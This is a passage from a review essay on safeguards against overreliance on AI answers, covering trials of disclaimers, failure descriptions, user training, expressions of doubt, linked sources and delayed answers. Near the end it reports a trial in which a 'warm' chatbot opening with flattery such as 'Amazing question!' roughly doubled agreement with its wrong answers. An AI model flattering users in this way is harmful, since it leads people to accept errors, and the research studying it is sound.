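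Yu and colleagues describe the outcome as better calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the answers are. The trial could not show this, because none of the answers contained an error. A participant who became equally suspicious of every answer would have counted as improved.

The other trial, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), predates ChatGPT. Its 32 participants read four questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants. The replies came from real answers by Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant that clinicians had judged harmful in the circumstances. For example, when a person with asthma who took a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, the assistant listed common painkillers, including aspirin. Two of the four assistants added that the information was "not an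 alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with this disclaimer and in 4 of the 64 without it. (The paper reports a chi-squared value of 43.5 for this comparison, but these counts give about 12, which would still be strong evidence if each person had answered only once.) But they also said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of all 128 cases (42%), and the paper reports no significant effect of the disclaimer on that choice. It did find that participants chose to follow the advice more often when the assistant repeated their question correctly (33 cases) than when it garbled the question (21 cases), so evidence that the assistant had heard them properly made its bad medical advice more convincing.

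The interviews suggest how a disclaimer can work against its purpose. One participant liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer", and others thought it made the assistant seem more professional. Most said it reminded them not to follow the advice without question. Others considered it obvious, or a way for the company to protect itself, and some expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time.

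### Less trust in AI, but the same belief in an article

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a more forceful general warning than a one-line notice in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Before participants read a misleading AI-written article, the researchers gave some of them a message designed to lower their trust in AI-generated information. The article influenced readers' reasoning in two experiments with 1,223 people in total, according to the study's preprint.

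Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed this study and 17 others, report that the message lowered trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the article's influence. Participants can apparently agree that AI is unreliable and still reason from AI output they have just read.

Debunking the article afterwards did help, according to the Royal Society, which published the study. But a correction has to address the particular false claim, and a developer doesn't know in advance which of a chatbot's answers will be wrong. The study's readers, unlike ordinary chatbot users, also had not asked the AI a question and had no task to finish.

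### Why the results differ

The effects in the other five trials can be converted to the scale used for product warnings. These conversions are rough and do not account for some people giving several answers. A positive figure means more caution.

| Trial | Form of the warning | Outcome | Approximate effect (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Prominent fixed notice | Not switching to the AI's diagnosis | 0 |
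| Bo and colleagues | Last sentence of the advice | Not following wrong advice on logic questions | 0.12 |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | End of each tutor reply | Losing fewer marks | 0.13 |
| Yu and colleagues | Panel and labels below the answer | Opening the source panel | 0.16 |
| Yu and colleagues | Panel and labels below the answer | Intention to check | 0.24 |
| Bickmore and colleagues | Spoken after the advice | Saying they would contact a professional | 0.31 |

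The two effects on stated intentions match or exceed the average effect of having a product warning, while the four on behaviour are all smaller. This may be because it is easier to say you will check than to do it. A participant who says they will call a doctor doesn't have to find the number, wait for an appointment or pay for it. The question also comes straight after a disclaimer that mentions doctors, so participants may guess which answer the researchers want.

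Wording may explain part of the gap. The voice assistants' disclaimer referred to a doctor, and the Chinese panel recommended authoritative sources and professionals. "Check important info" leaves users to decide which information is important and where to check it. No trial has compared these wordings while keeping everything else the same.

People's own ratings of how much a warning affected them are weaker evidence than their intentions. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, too few to show whether warnings work. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence almost as high for texts that had no disclaimer (3.12 out of 5) as for texts that had one (3.23 to 3.40).

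A warning's position may also matter. In both trials that hinted at less reliance on wrong advice, the disclaimer was part of the AI's reply, so anyone who read to the end would have seen it. The medical students saw a separate notice, like the one ChatGPT displays outside its replies. If position explains the difference, the more promising results don't apply to the notice most ChatGPT users see. But the trials also differed in participants, tasks and wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

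Another possible explanation is that participants differed in how much they relied on the advice to begin with. A warning can't do much to reduce reliance among people who already ignore the advice, as most of the medical students did. The crowdworkers who saw plain advice, however, followed 56% of the wrong answers on the logic questions. Self-reported trust is a poor guide to reliance. The database students rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7 before the trial, yet most changed at least one selection after talking to the tutor.

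A warning appears more useful when more of the advice is wrong. All of the voice assistants' advice was harmful, the tutor was often misleading on the question that counted, and half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. With today's more accurate chatbots, the same warning could lead users to reject more right answers, and trials with mostly bad advice can't detect that effect.

### The steps that trials seldom measure

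Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance itself from scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) and verification (comparing the answer with another source), which are steps through which a warning has to work. They also separate attempted from successful verification.

In the review's classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. The three that included a general warning, by Kıyak's group, Spearing's group, and Bo, Wan and Anderson, are listed in the table as studies of reliance alone. This is slightly too strict, because Spearing's group also measured trust in AI. Even so, most of what happens between the warning and the decision remains unobserved.

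This makes a null result hard to interpret. The medical students may not have read the notice, may have read it and learned nothing new, or may have doubted the advice but had no way to check it. A more visible notice might help in the first case but would not help in the other two. A positive result is just as hard to interpret. The crowdworkers who followed wrong advice less often may have examined its reasoning and found the flaw, or they may have become more attached to their first answers. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, which favours the first explanation, but that increase was within the range of chance.

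Some of these steps would be easy to record. A trial could track whether participants looked at the warning, ask them to mark the sentences they doubted, and log what they opened in a search engine. Access to a search engine would also let them follow the warning. The trial with older Chinese adults came closest by counting who opened the source panel, but the panel was brief and contained nothing that could have shown an answer to be wrong.

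Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They also point out that companies that post disclaimers usually advertise the same products as reliable. Trial participants see the warning without the advertising, so trials may overstate how well the same warning works on people who have heard for months how capable the system is.

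### Months of daily exposure

The longest-standing doubt about warnings is that people stop noticing them. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes a "familiarity effect" as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. People's ratings of how well they know a product don't closely match their actual experience with it, so someone trying a new AI system may feel familiar with it after a few exchanges, especially if it looks like other chat windows.

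Purmehdi's meta-analysis seems to contradict this, since more frequent exposure went with slightly stronger effects (r = 0.12). But the studies behind that figure seldom tested high levels of exposure, and some measured exposure by how much a person smoked or drank. Heavy smokers see many warnings, but they also differ from light smokers in other ways. Warnings could therefore still wear out after hundreds or thousands of repetitions, the range that matters for a chatbot.

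No published trial appears to have tested months of daily exposure to a general AI warning. The medical students saw their warning with at most three cases, and the crowdworkers saw theirs on four answers. A person who reads 20 chatbot answers a day has the standing notice on screen for about 3,600 answers in six months. The nearest evidence on repetition comes from the approval prompts in Claude Code, where testers who had already answered 50 or more were much less likely to reject a dangerous command. People may learn to ignore a line of small print even sooner because, unlike those prompts, it doesn't interrupt them or require a click.

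A short trial could also miss effects of long exposure that run in the other direction. A user who has caught several errors may take the notice more seriously than a beginner, or may have learned from those errors which kinds of answer to check and no longer need the notice. A company could test this by randomly assigning new users to see the notice always, only in their first week, or never, and comparing how often they open sources or correct the chatbot over the following months. The test would cost little, because companies already record much of this activity.

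Bo and colleagues expect fixed disclaimers to work best for new users and in short or occasional interactions. To make the effect last, they suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are particularly likely. People would then see it less often and have more reason to heed it, but it would no longer be a general warning, because it would mark specific answers to check.

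## Trials of specific information about failures and of training

A general warning leaves users to guess which answers are wrong. If they know where a system tends to fail, they can in principle reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Training can teach them this in advance. Researchers have tested both, and some of the results are encouraging, but they are weaker than summaries of them suggest.

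### Telling people where an AI fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a test of good instructions for use. It tested "behavior descriptions", short statements of how an AI performs on one kind of input, such as that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. The 225 participants, all American crowdworkers, each did one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying ten species of bird. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with behavior descriptions.

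The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control where it failed. Each participant labelled 30 items.

| Items | AI's accuracy | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary items | 95% | Any | Any | Any |
| 5 from one weak spot | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 from another weak spot | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

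A description appeared only beside the ten items from the model's weak spots. Next to a review full of exclamation marks, for instance, people read that the model was 20% accurate on that type of review. Everyone who saw the model's answers had also read that it was 90% accurate overall, although it was only 73% accurate on the 30 items.

People with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points when judging reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and about 8 points when judging birds (0 to 16). The three groups did not differ significantly on satellite images.

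These comparisons combine the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having an AI at all. A developer deciding whether to write such descriptions needs to compare AI users who have them with AI users who don't. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those two groups in any task. Descriptions significantly improved accuracy in only one of the six weak spots, woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse there than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage. Because the AI was wrong about four woodpeckers in five, this is fair evidence that the descriptions stopped people from following wrong advice.

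Blanchard and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance across all three tasks. The results don't show that descriptions seldom work either, because an experiment with 25 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect.

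### Correcting known failures and relying on the rest

Cabrera and colleagues suggest that descriptions help people correct the AI on inputs where they know it fails, and follow it more readily elsewhere, because errors confined to a known weak spot don't make the whole system look unreliable.

More consistently, and unexpectedly to the researchers, people given descriptions seemed to rely more on the AI for ordinary reviews, which carried no description. On these reviews, they outperformed people working alone by roughly 20 points, compared with roughly 13 points for people given only the AI's answers. The descriptions may therefore have added about 7 points, but that difference was not statistically significant, so this second effect is a plausible explanation rather than an established one.

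The AI gets 19 of the 20 ordinary items right and three of the other ten, so a person who accepts every answer gets 22 of the 30 right. If a person follows the AI on the ordinary items but ignores it on the other ten, and is right on each of those with probability *a*, the expected total is 19 + 10*a*. This is higher than 22 whenever *a* is above 30%.

| Task | Accuracy working alone | Accepting every AI answer | Following the AI except where a description appears |
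|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 56% | 73% | 82% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | about 93% |

(The last column assumes that people are as accurate on the weak spots as on other items.) Describing the AI's failures could improve results very little on the satellite task, because people were already better than the AI and could see most of its errors without help. A description is most useful to people who can do the task reasonably well but would not notice the AI's failure themselves, as with the woodpeckers.

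On the reviews, people who were given descriptions of the AI's weak spots still averaged below the 73% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. They rejected many correct answers on ordinary reviews, and they did no better on the weak spots than people without descriptions. The second result is odd because a review can only be genuine or fake, so if an AI is correct on 20% of the reviews in a weak spot, the opposite answer is correct on 80%. A person who reversed the AI's answer wherever a description appeared and accepted it elsewhere would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%.

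Cabrera and colleagues think that people in this task did not know whether to override the AI. If so, a percentage was the wrong way to present the information, and telling them to "choose the other answer" might have worked better. Real instructions for use have the same problem, because they often state accuracy on some group of inputs and leave readers to decide what to do about it.

People also needed practice. Among those given descriptions, accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per item on reviews, or 18 points over the session, and by half as much on birds. But they did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, helpful or worth using again than people without descriptions did, so a survey of users' attitudes would have missed any benefit.

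### Ratings for each of ChatGPT's answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* took the same idea further in a trial with a language model. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

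The physicians with this information scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the comparison group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had the same AI advice, so this is a more direct test than most of the comparisons in the bird and review experiment.

The physicians received a general accuracy figure and a case-by-case rating together, so either could be responsible for the result. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. The score was averaged over all six cases, so it is unclear whether physicians rejected more bad advice, used more of the good advice, or both.

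The ratings have a large practical advantage because nobody had to know in advance where ChatGPT would fail. But software that assesses every answer as it appears is a change to the product, and a manual could not include its ratings.

### Lessons about AI in general

Most organisations can't build such a system, but they can teach their staff. In a 2022 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave lay people different tutorials on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. The tutorials differed in whether they were interactive and whether they covered machine learning in general or the particular model participants were about to use.

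An interactive tutorial about the particular model reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task. No tutorial changed how much people who were poor at the task relied on the model, though they most needed protection. This fits the arithmetic above, because learning that a model is weak on some input helps only people who have a better answer of their own.

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to be enough either. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared people at five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning, and reports that people at every level trusted wrong recommendations. It suggests that mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning for interpreting a model's results, although many courses for the public deliberately leave out the mathematics.

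Teaching people which questions not to ask is a shorter and more practical lesson. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched a brief animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. The analysis covered 592 people, who rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about a series of health scenarios.

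| Group | Intention to ask in higher-risk scenarios, out of 5 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.12 | 2.98 to 3.27 |
| Images | 2.69 | 2.54 to 2.83 |
| Animation | 2.42 | 2.27 to 2.56 |

People became more cautious in higher-risk scenarios, but their intentions for lower-risk scenarios did not change (p = 0.80). A good safeguard should produce this pattern, and general warnings have seldom done so.

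Converted to the correlation scale used for product warnings, the effect is about 0.32 for the animation and 0.20 for the images. The larger effect is about the same as that of the voice assistants' disclaimer on people's stated plans to contact a professional. But both are effects on intentions, and trials that measured behaviour found smaller effects. Ayre and colleagues call their study an "initial step". The trial also measured willingness to ask ChatGPT high-risk questions, which is a step before overreliance, because a person can ask such a question and still call a doctor.

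### Practising with failures

Researchers in industrial automation have long suspected that people learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants received wrong recommendations, while others were only told that failures could happen. The researchers measured how much of the available information each person looked up before accepting the aid's advice.

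People who had experienced failures during training checked more, but most still did not check everything they needed to. The training reduced complacency (the habit of checking automation too little) but did not eliminate it.

Experiencing one kind of failure may not make people more careful about another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey again trained 24 people, but this time the failures were misses, in which the aid raised no alarm although something had gone wrong. Those who experienced misses became less complacent about the alarm and made fewer errors of omission than those who had only been told that failures might occur. They were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses, though, which could also be wrong, and made no fewer errors of commission.

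The experiment had about a dozen people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. If the pattern is real, a course on AI would need to cover each of the many important ways a general-purpose chatbot can fail. For example, lawyers who practise spotting invented cases may learn to look up every citation and still overlook a false quotation from a real decision.

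Practice with failures can also make people too suspicious. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged hotel reviews with an AI's help. Some of them first practised on eight AI judgements, looking for mistakes in the advice and in the words the AI had highlighted as evidence. After each one, they learned whether the AI had been right. The researchers expected this to help people judge when to rely on the AI, but those who practised relied on it less without becoming better at telling good advice from bad, and they underestimated its accuracy.

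He and colleagues attribute this to seeing the system's weaknesses so early. The choice of practice tasks may also have contributed. The AI was wrong in four of the eight, so anyone who took them as typical would have expected it to be right only half the time. Rare failures are hard to teach from a realistic set of examples, because the AI would be correct in most of them, but a set full of failures makes failures seem more common than they are. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, likewise found that automation failures affect people's later behaviour more strongly than good experiences do.

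The tasks also differed. Operators in the simulated plant could check the aid's diagnosis against the instruments, but nobody can look up whether the writer of a hotel review really stayed at the hotel. Suspicion probably leads people to check an aid's advice if they can, and otherwise to reject all of it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, concludes that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin experiments support the claim about training if "prevented" means eliminated, but participants who had experienced failures did check more, so the results are not a reason to give up on training.

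### Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course, far more instruction than most AI users will ever receive. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate AI output critically.

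Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical sources. Half were given the model's own recommendations, and half were given a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

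| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three cases, where it would have been twice the average, or about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. Using ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of each group used it, so the loss was probably even larger among physicians who read the flawed advice.

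So the training was not enough. The trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken the course. *Trust or Verify*, the trial's registration, states that the aim was to measure the extent of automation bias, which did not require an untrained group. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on the reasoning score because of the same errors, the course halved the harm. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 7, it doubled the harm.

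A 2023 field experiment included in the review by Blanchard and colleagues makes the last possibility more plausible. One of the tasks Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group was a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants without AI solved it correctly about 84% of the time, those with GPT-4 about 70%, and those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts about 60%. The introduction taught people to get more out of the model and may have made them more confident in its answers. The physicians' course combined prompting with critical evaluation, so its two halves might have worked against each other.

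The physicians' trial also compared flawed AI advice with good AI advice rather than with no AI. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for trained colleagues with only conventional sources. Scores from separate trials aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that even physicians who received the planted errors may have done better than they would have without ChatGPT.

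In that earlier trial, the model working alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points. The physicians may have asked it incomplete questions or disregarded correct answers. Trained physicians seem to lose points by following bad advice in one trial and by underusing good advice in the other, and more caution would help only with the first problem.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* shows the same difficulty in 185 medical students, comparing their diagnostic accuracy before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

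### Why specific information is hard to keep useful

The researchers in the bird and review experiment designed the weak spots themselves, but a developer has to find them by testing. Estimating accuracy on one kind of question to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 graded answers, so a modest list of 50 kinds takes about 5,000, and someone has to repeat the work for each new version. Cabrera and colleagues point out that existing software can rerun such tests on an updated model. This helps when answers can be checked against a simple key, as in bird identification, but it helps less with legal research or medical advice, where an expert must grade each answer.

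Many failures of general-purpose models are also hard to describe briefly. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work by Gagan Bansal and others showing that people work best with systems whose errors are predictable and simple to define. Confusing two particular woodpeckers is an error of this kind. But when a chatbot answers one question about drug doses correctly and gets a nearly identical one wrong, an accurate description of its weakness might be no more useful than a general warning.

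Adding detail is a poor remedy. *Misplaced Trust* recommends giving people selected, relevant information rather than a large amount of it. Cabrera and colleagues advise keeping descriptions simple and covering only failures that are common or have serious consequences, partly because people start to ignore constant alerts. A long system card can be the wrong document for a user in the middle of a task, even if it is accurate and complete.

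Descriptions also go out of date. The trial of 44 physicians used ChatGPT-4o and the later one with ratings used ChatGPT-5.1, so a course built around the first model's typical mistakes would have needed checking before the second trial. An outdated description is often worse than none. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, including 100 about drug interactions and 100 about rare diseases. The old model answers 20% of the drug questions and 90% of the rest correctly. The new model answers 40% of the rare-disease questions and 95% of the rest correctly. Users are right 60% of the time when they work alone, and they follow the model unless a description tells them not to. With the new model, they would get 895 questions right without a description, but 860 if the old description told them not to follow the model on drug interactions.

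| Model | Description that users have | Correct results of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 830 |
| Old | Weak on drug interactions | 870 |
| New | None | 895 |
| New | Weak on drug interactions (outdated) | 860 |
| New | Weak on rare diseases (current) | 915 |

Users of the new model do worse with the outdated description than with none. They also do worse than they did with the old model, although the new one is better overall. They disregard good answers about drugs and accept bad ones about rare diseases. People who learned about the old model's weakness in a course or from experience would make the same mistakes, and their habits are harder for a company to change than a web page.

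Cabrera and colleagues see describing known failures to users as an intermediate solution while developers improve the model. They argue that fixing one problem in a neural network often causes failures elsewhere, and that the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find.

Even correct and current information has to reach people when they need it. The descriptions in the experiment appeared beside the items concerned, so people did not have to open a document, remember it, or recognise that it applied. The city's lawyer in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* already knew that her research tool was not built for Mississippi. A notice on any answer that cited a Mississippi case would have reminded her of this as she read the answer.

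Her tool's limit was also of a kind that changes slowly. Gaps in the sources a tool can search, or a chatbot's inability to examine a patient, usually remain when a new version of the model comes out, but accuracy figures for particular kinds of question may become outdated. A manual that a company revises once a year is therefore better suited to these lasting limits, while accuracy figures belong in the product, where the developer can update them whenever the model changes.

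## Trials of changes to the answer or the interface

A company that knows its system makes mistakes can warn users about them or change the product so that the mistakes do less harm. Safety engineers try first to remove a hazard, then to guard against whatever they can't remove, and they use warnings only for the danger that is left. For example, a factory should replace a toxic solvent if it can, enclose the process if it can't, and rely on a warning label only as a last resort. Warnings rank lowest because they protect only the people who notice, understand and obey them.

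Giving an AI agent read-only access can be enough to remove the hazard. A classifier that blocks dangerous commands, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, is a guard, because it works whether or not the user is paying attention. Chatbot answers are harder to guard, because a guard would have to recognise wrong answers reliably, and software that could do that could usually withhold or correct them.

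Researchers have therefore mostly tested weaker measures, which leave the wrong answer on the screen but change its wording, what appears beside it, or when the user sees it. The user still has to find the error, but checking takes less effort or is harder to skip when making a decision. If such changes work better than warnings and their drawbacks are acceptable, a notice or a manual is a poor substitute for them.

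### Why people skip checks

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. For example, they rarely send an automatic reply to their boss without reading it, because a mistake would be embarrassing.

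The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation followed wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because checking an explanation took much less work than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

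When an AI answers a question about a passage, its explanation saves no effort if checking it takes as long as reading the passage. This may explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not help.

One way to write the argument is that checking an answer is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the cost of acting on the error, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and each error costs an hour. A check is then worth up to 2.4 minutes, so reading a source for one minute pays off and searching for five minutes does not. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 29 seconds, and even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

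A general warning is meant to raise users' estimate of *p*, the probability that an answer is wrong, for every answer. Wording that expresses doubt about one answer raises the estimate for that answer, and a source beside the answer lowers *c*, the time and effort needed to check it. A compulsory pause makes every user spend some of that time anyway, so skipping the check saves less.

### Doubt in the wording

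In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of the three saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

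| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% |
| First-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

People were significantly more accurate when the AI expressed doubt in the first person than when it gave plain answers, but impersonal doubt did not significantly improve accuracy. Neither group shown expressions of doubt did better than people without AI, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

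An exploratory analysis compared answers that expressed doubt with answers that didn't, within each group. With first-person doubt, the share of wrong answers people followed fell from 56% to 48%, and the share of right answers fell from 92% to 89%. With impersonal doubt, the share fell from 67% to 52% for wrong answers and from 95% to 83% for right ones. Doubt therefore reduced overreliance, but people still followed about half of the wrong answers that expressed it.

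The researchers added expressions of doubt to a random half of the answers, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. In that respect it worked like a general warning. The first-person group was somewhat better than the plain group at rejecting even the wrong answers that expressed no doubt (44% correct, against 33%), perhaps because seeing doubt in some answers reminded people that any answer might be wrong.

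Of the 186 people who saw answers that expressed doubt, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question. Only five said the doubt was meant to make them check. A few thought the company wanted to avoid liability, and some people suspected the same of the voice assistants' disclaimers.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually justify their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that helps. In theTrial, 308 people were asked eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and saw answers from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their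 own searches.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, as a safeguard should. When an answer came with both an explanation and sources, people relied on wrong answers at nearly the same rate as when they saw an answer alone. Of these formats, the combination is closest to what many assistants now show.

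The rates for wrong answers look high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong even without AI.

Blanchard and colleagues use this trial to distinguish features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it look more authoritative. An explanation of a fact often only makes the answer look more authoritative. A reader can check a proposed route through a maze against the maze, but a paragraph about Brazil's population adds claims that the reader can't check without leaving the page.

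An explanation can still expose an error if it contradicts itself. The wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is roughly half rather than two-thirds. People nonetheless followed 70% of wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

Participants opened at least one linked source for about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, most participants gave a wrong answer even if they opened a source, but those who opened one answered correctly more often (37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not). People who choose to check may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

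### Evidence on the same page

Putting the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer removes some of the effort of checking it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. They could open two documents behind each verdict with one click, in the same window. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

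| Behaviour | Links to websites (2025 trial) | Documents in the page (2026 trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened any evidence | 61% of people | 1% |
| Opened evidence every time | 15% | 64%, who opened both documents |

Some of this gap probably comes from the task, because fact-checking encourages people to look at evidence and the option to "do more research" may have reminded them to. In an early version of the study, some people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers redesigned the task. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the effort of leaving the page also matters.

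The trial can't show whether the documents reduced overreliance, because everyone had them. People used the AI's verdict in 36% of the cases where it was wrong and 73% of those where it was right, and neither of two kinds of explanation changed these rates significantly. Explanations did reduce checking. Only 55% to 57% of people with an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one.

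### Making people think first

Another approach is to delay the AI's answer so that people can form their own first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right 75% of the time. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

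When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people with these designs chose it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the rates were 26% and 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The designs did not improve results overall. People chose the right ingredient in 57% of all cases with them and 56% without. They did much better with the designs when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when it was right.

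People also rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but those differences could be due to chance. Higher ratings of trust and preference went with worse performance, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might choose the wrong one.

The benefit was also uneven. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that people already inclined to reason things through gained the most. People given a delay may still not use it to think.

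Delaying the answer can also confuse people. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool for checking AI answers about food science and reports a small user study in which people saw the retrieved evidence before the answer. One participant inspected the evidence first, as intended, but another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button that revealed the answer. A language model also wrote the summary of the evidence, so anyone who trusted the summary could miss whatever it left out.

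### A friendly chatbot beside a search button

Design can also increase overreliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer was wrong for half of the questions. Some people used a neutral version, while others used a warm one that gave the same information with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" A button below the chat opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

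Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03). Warmth had no significant effect on the number of correct answers, perhaps because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

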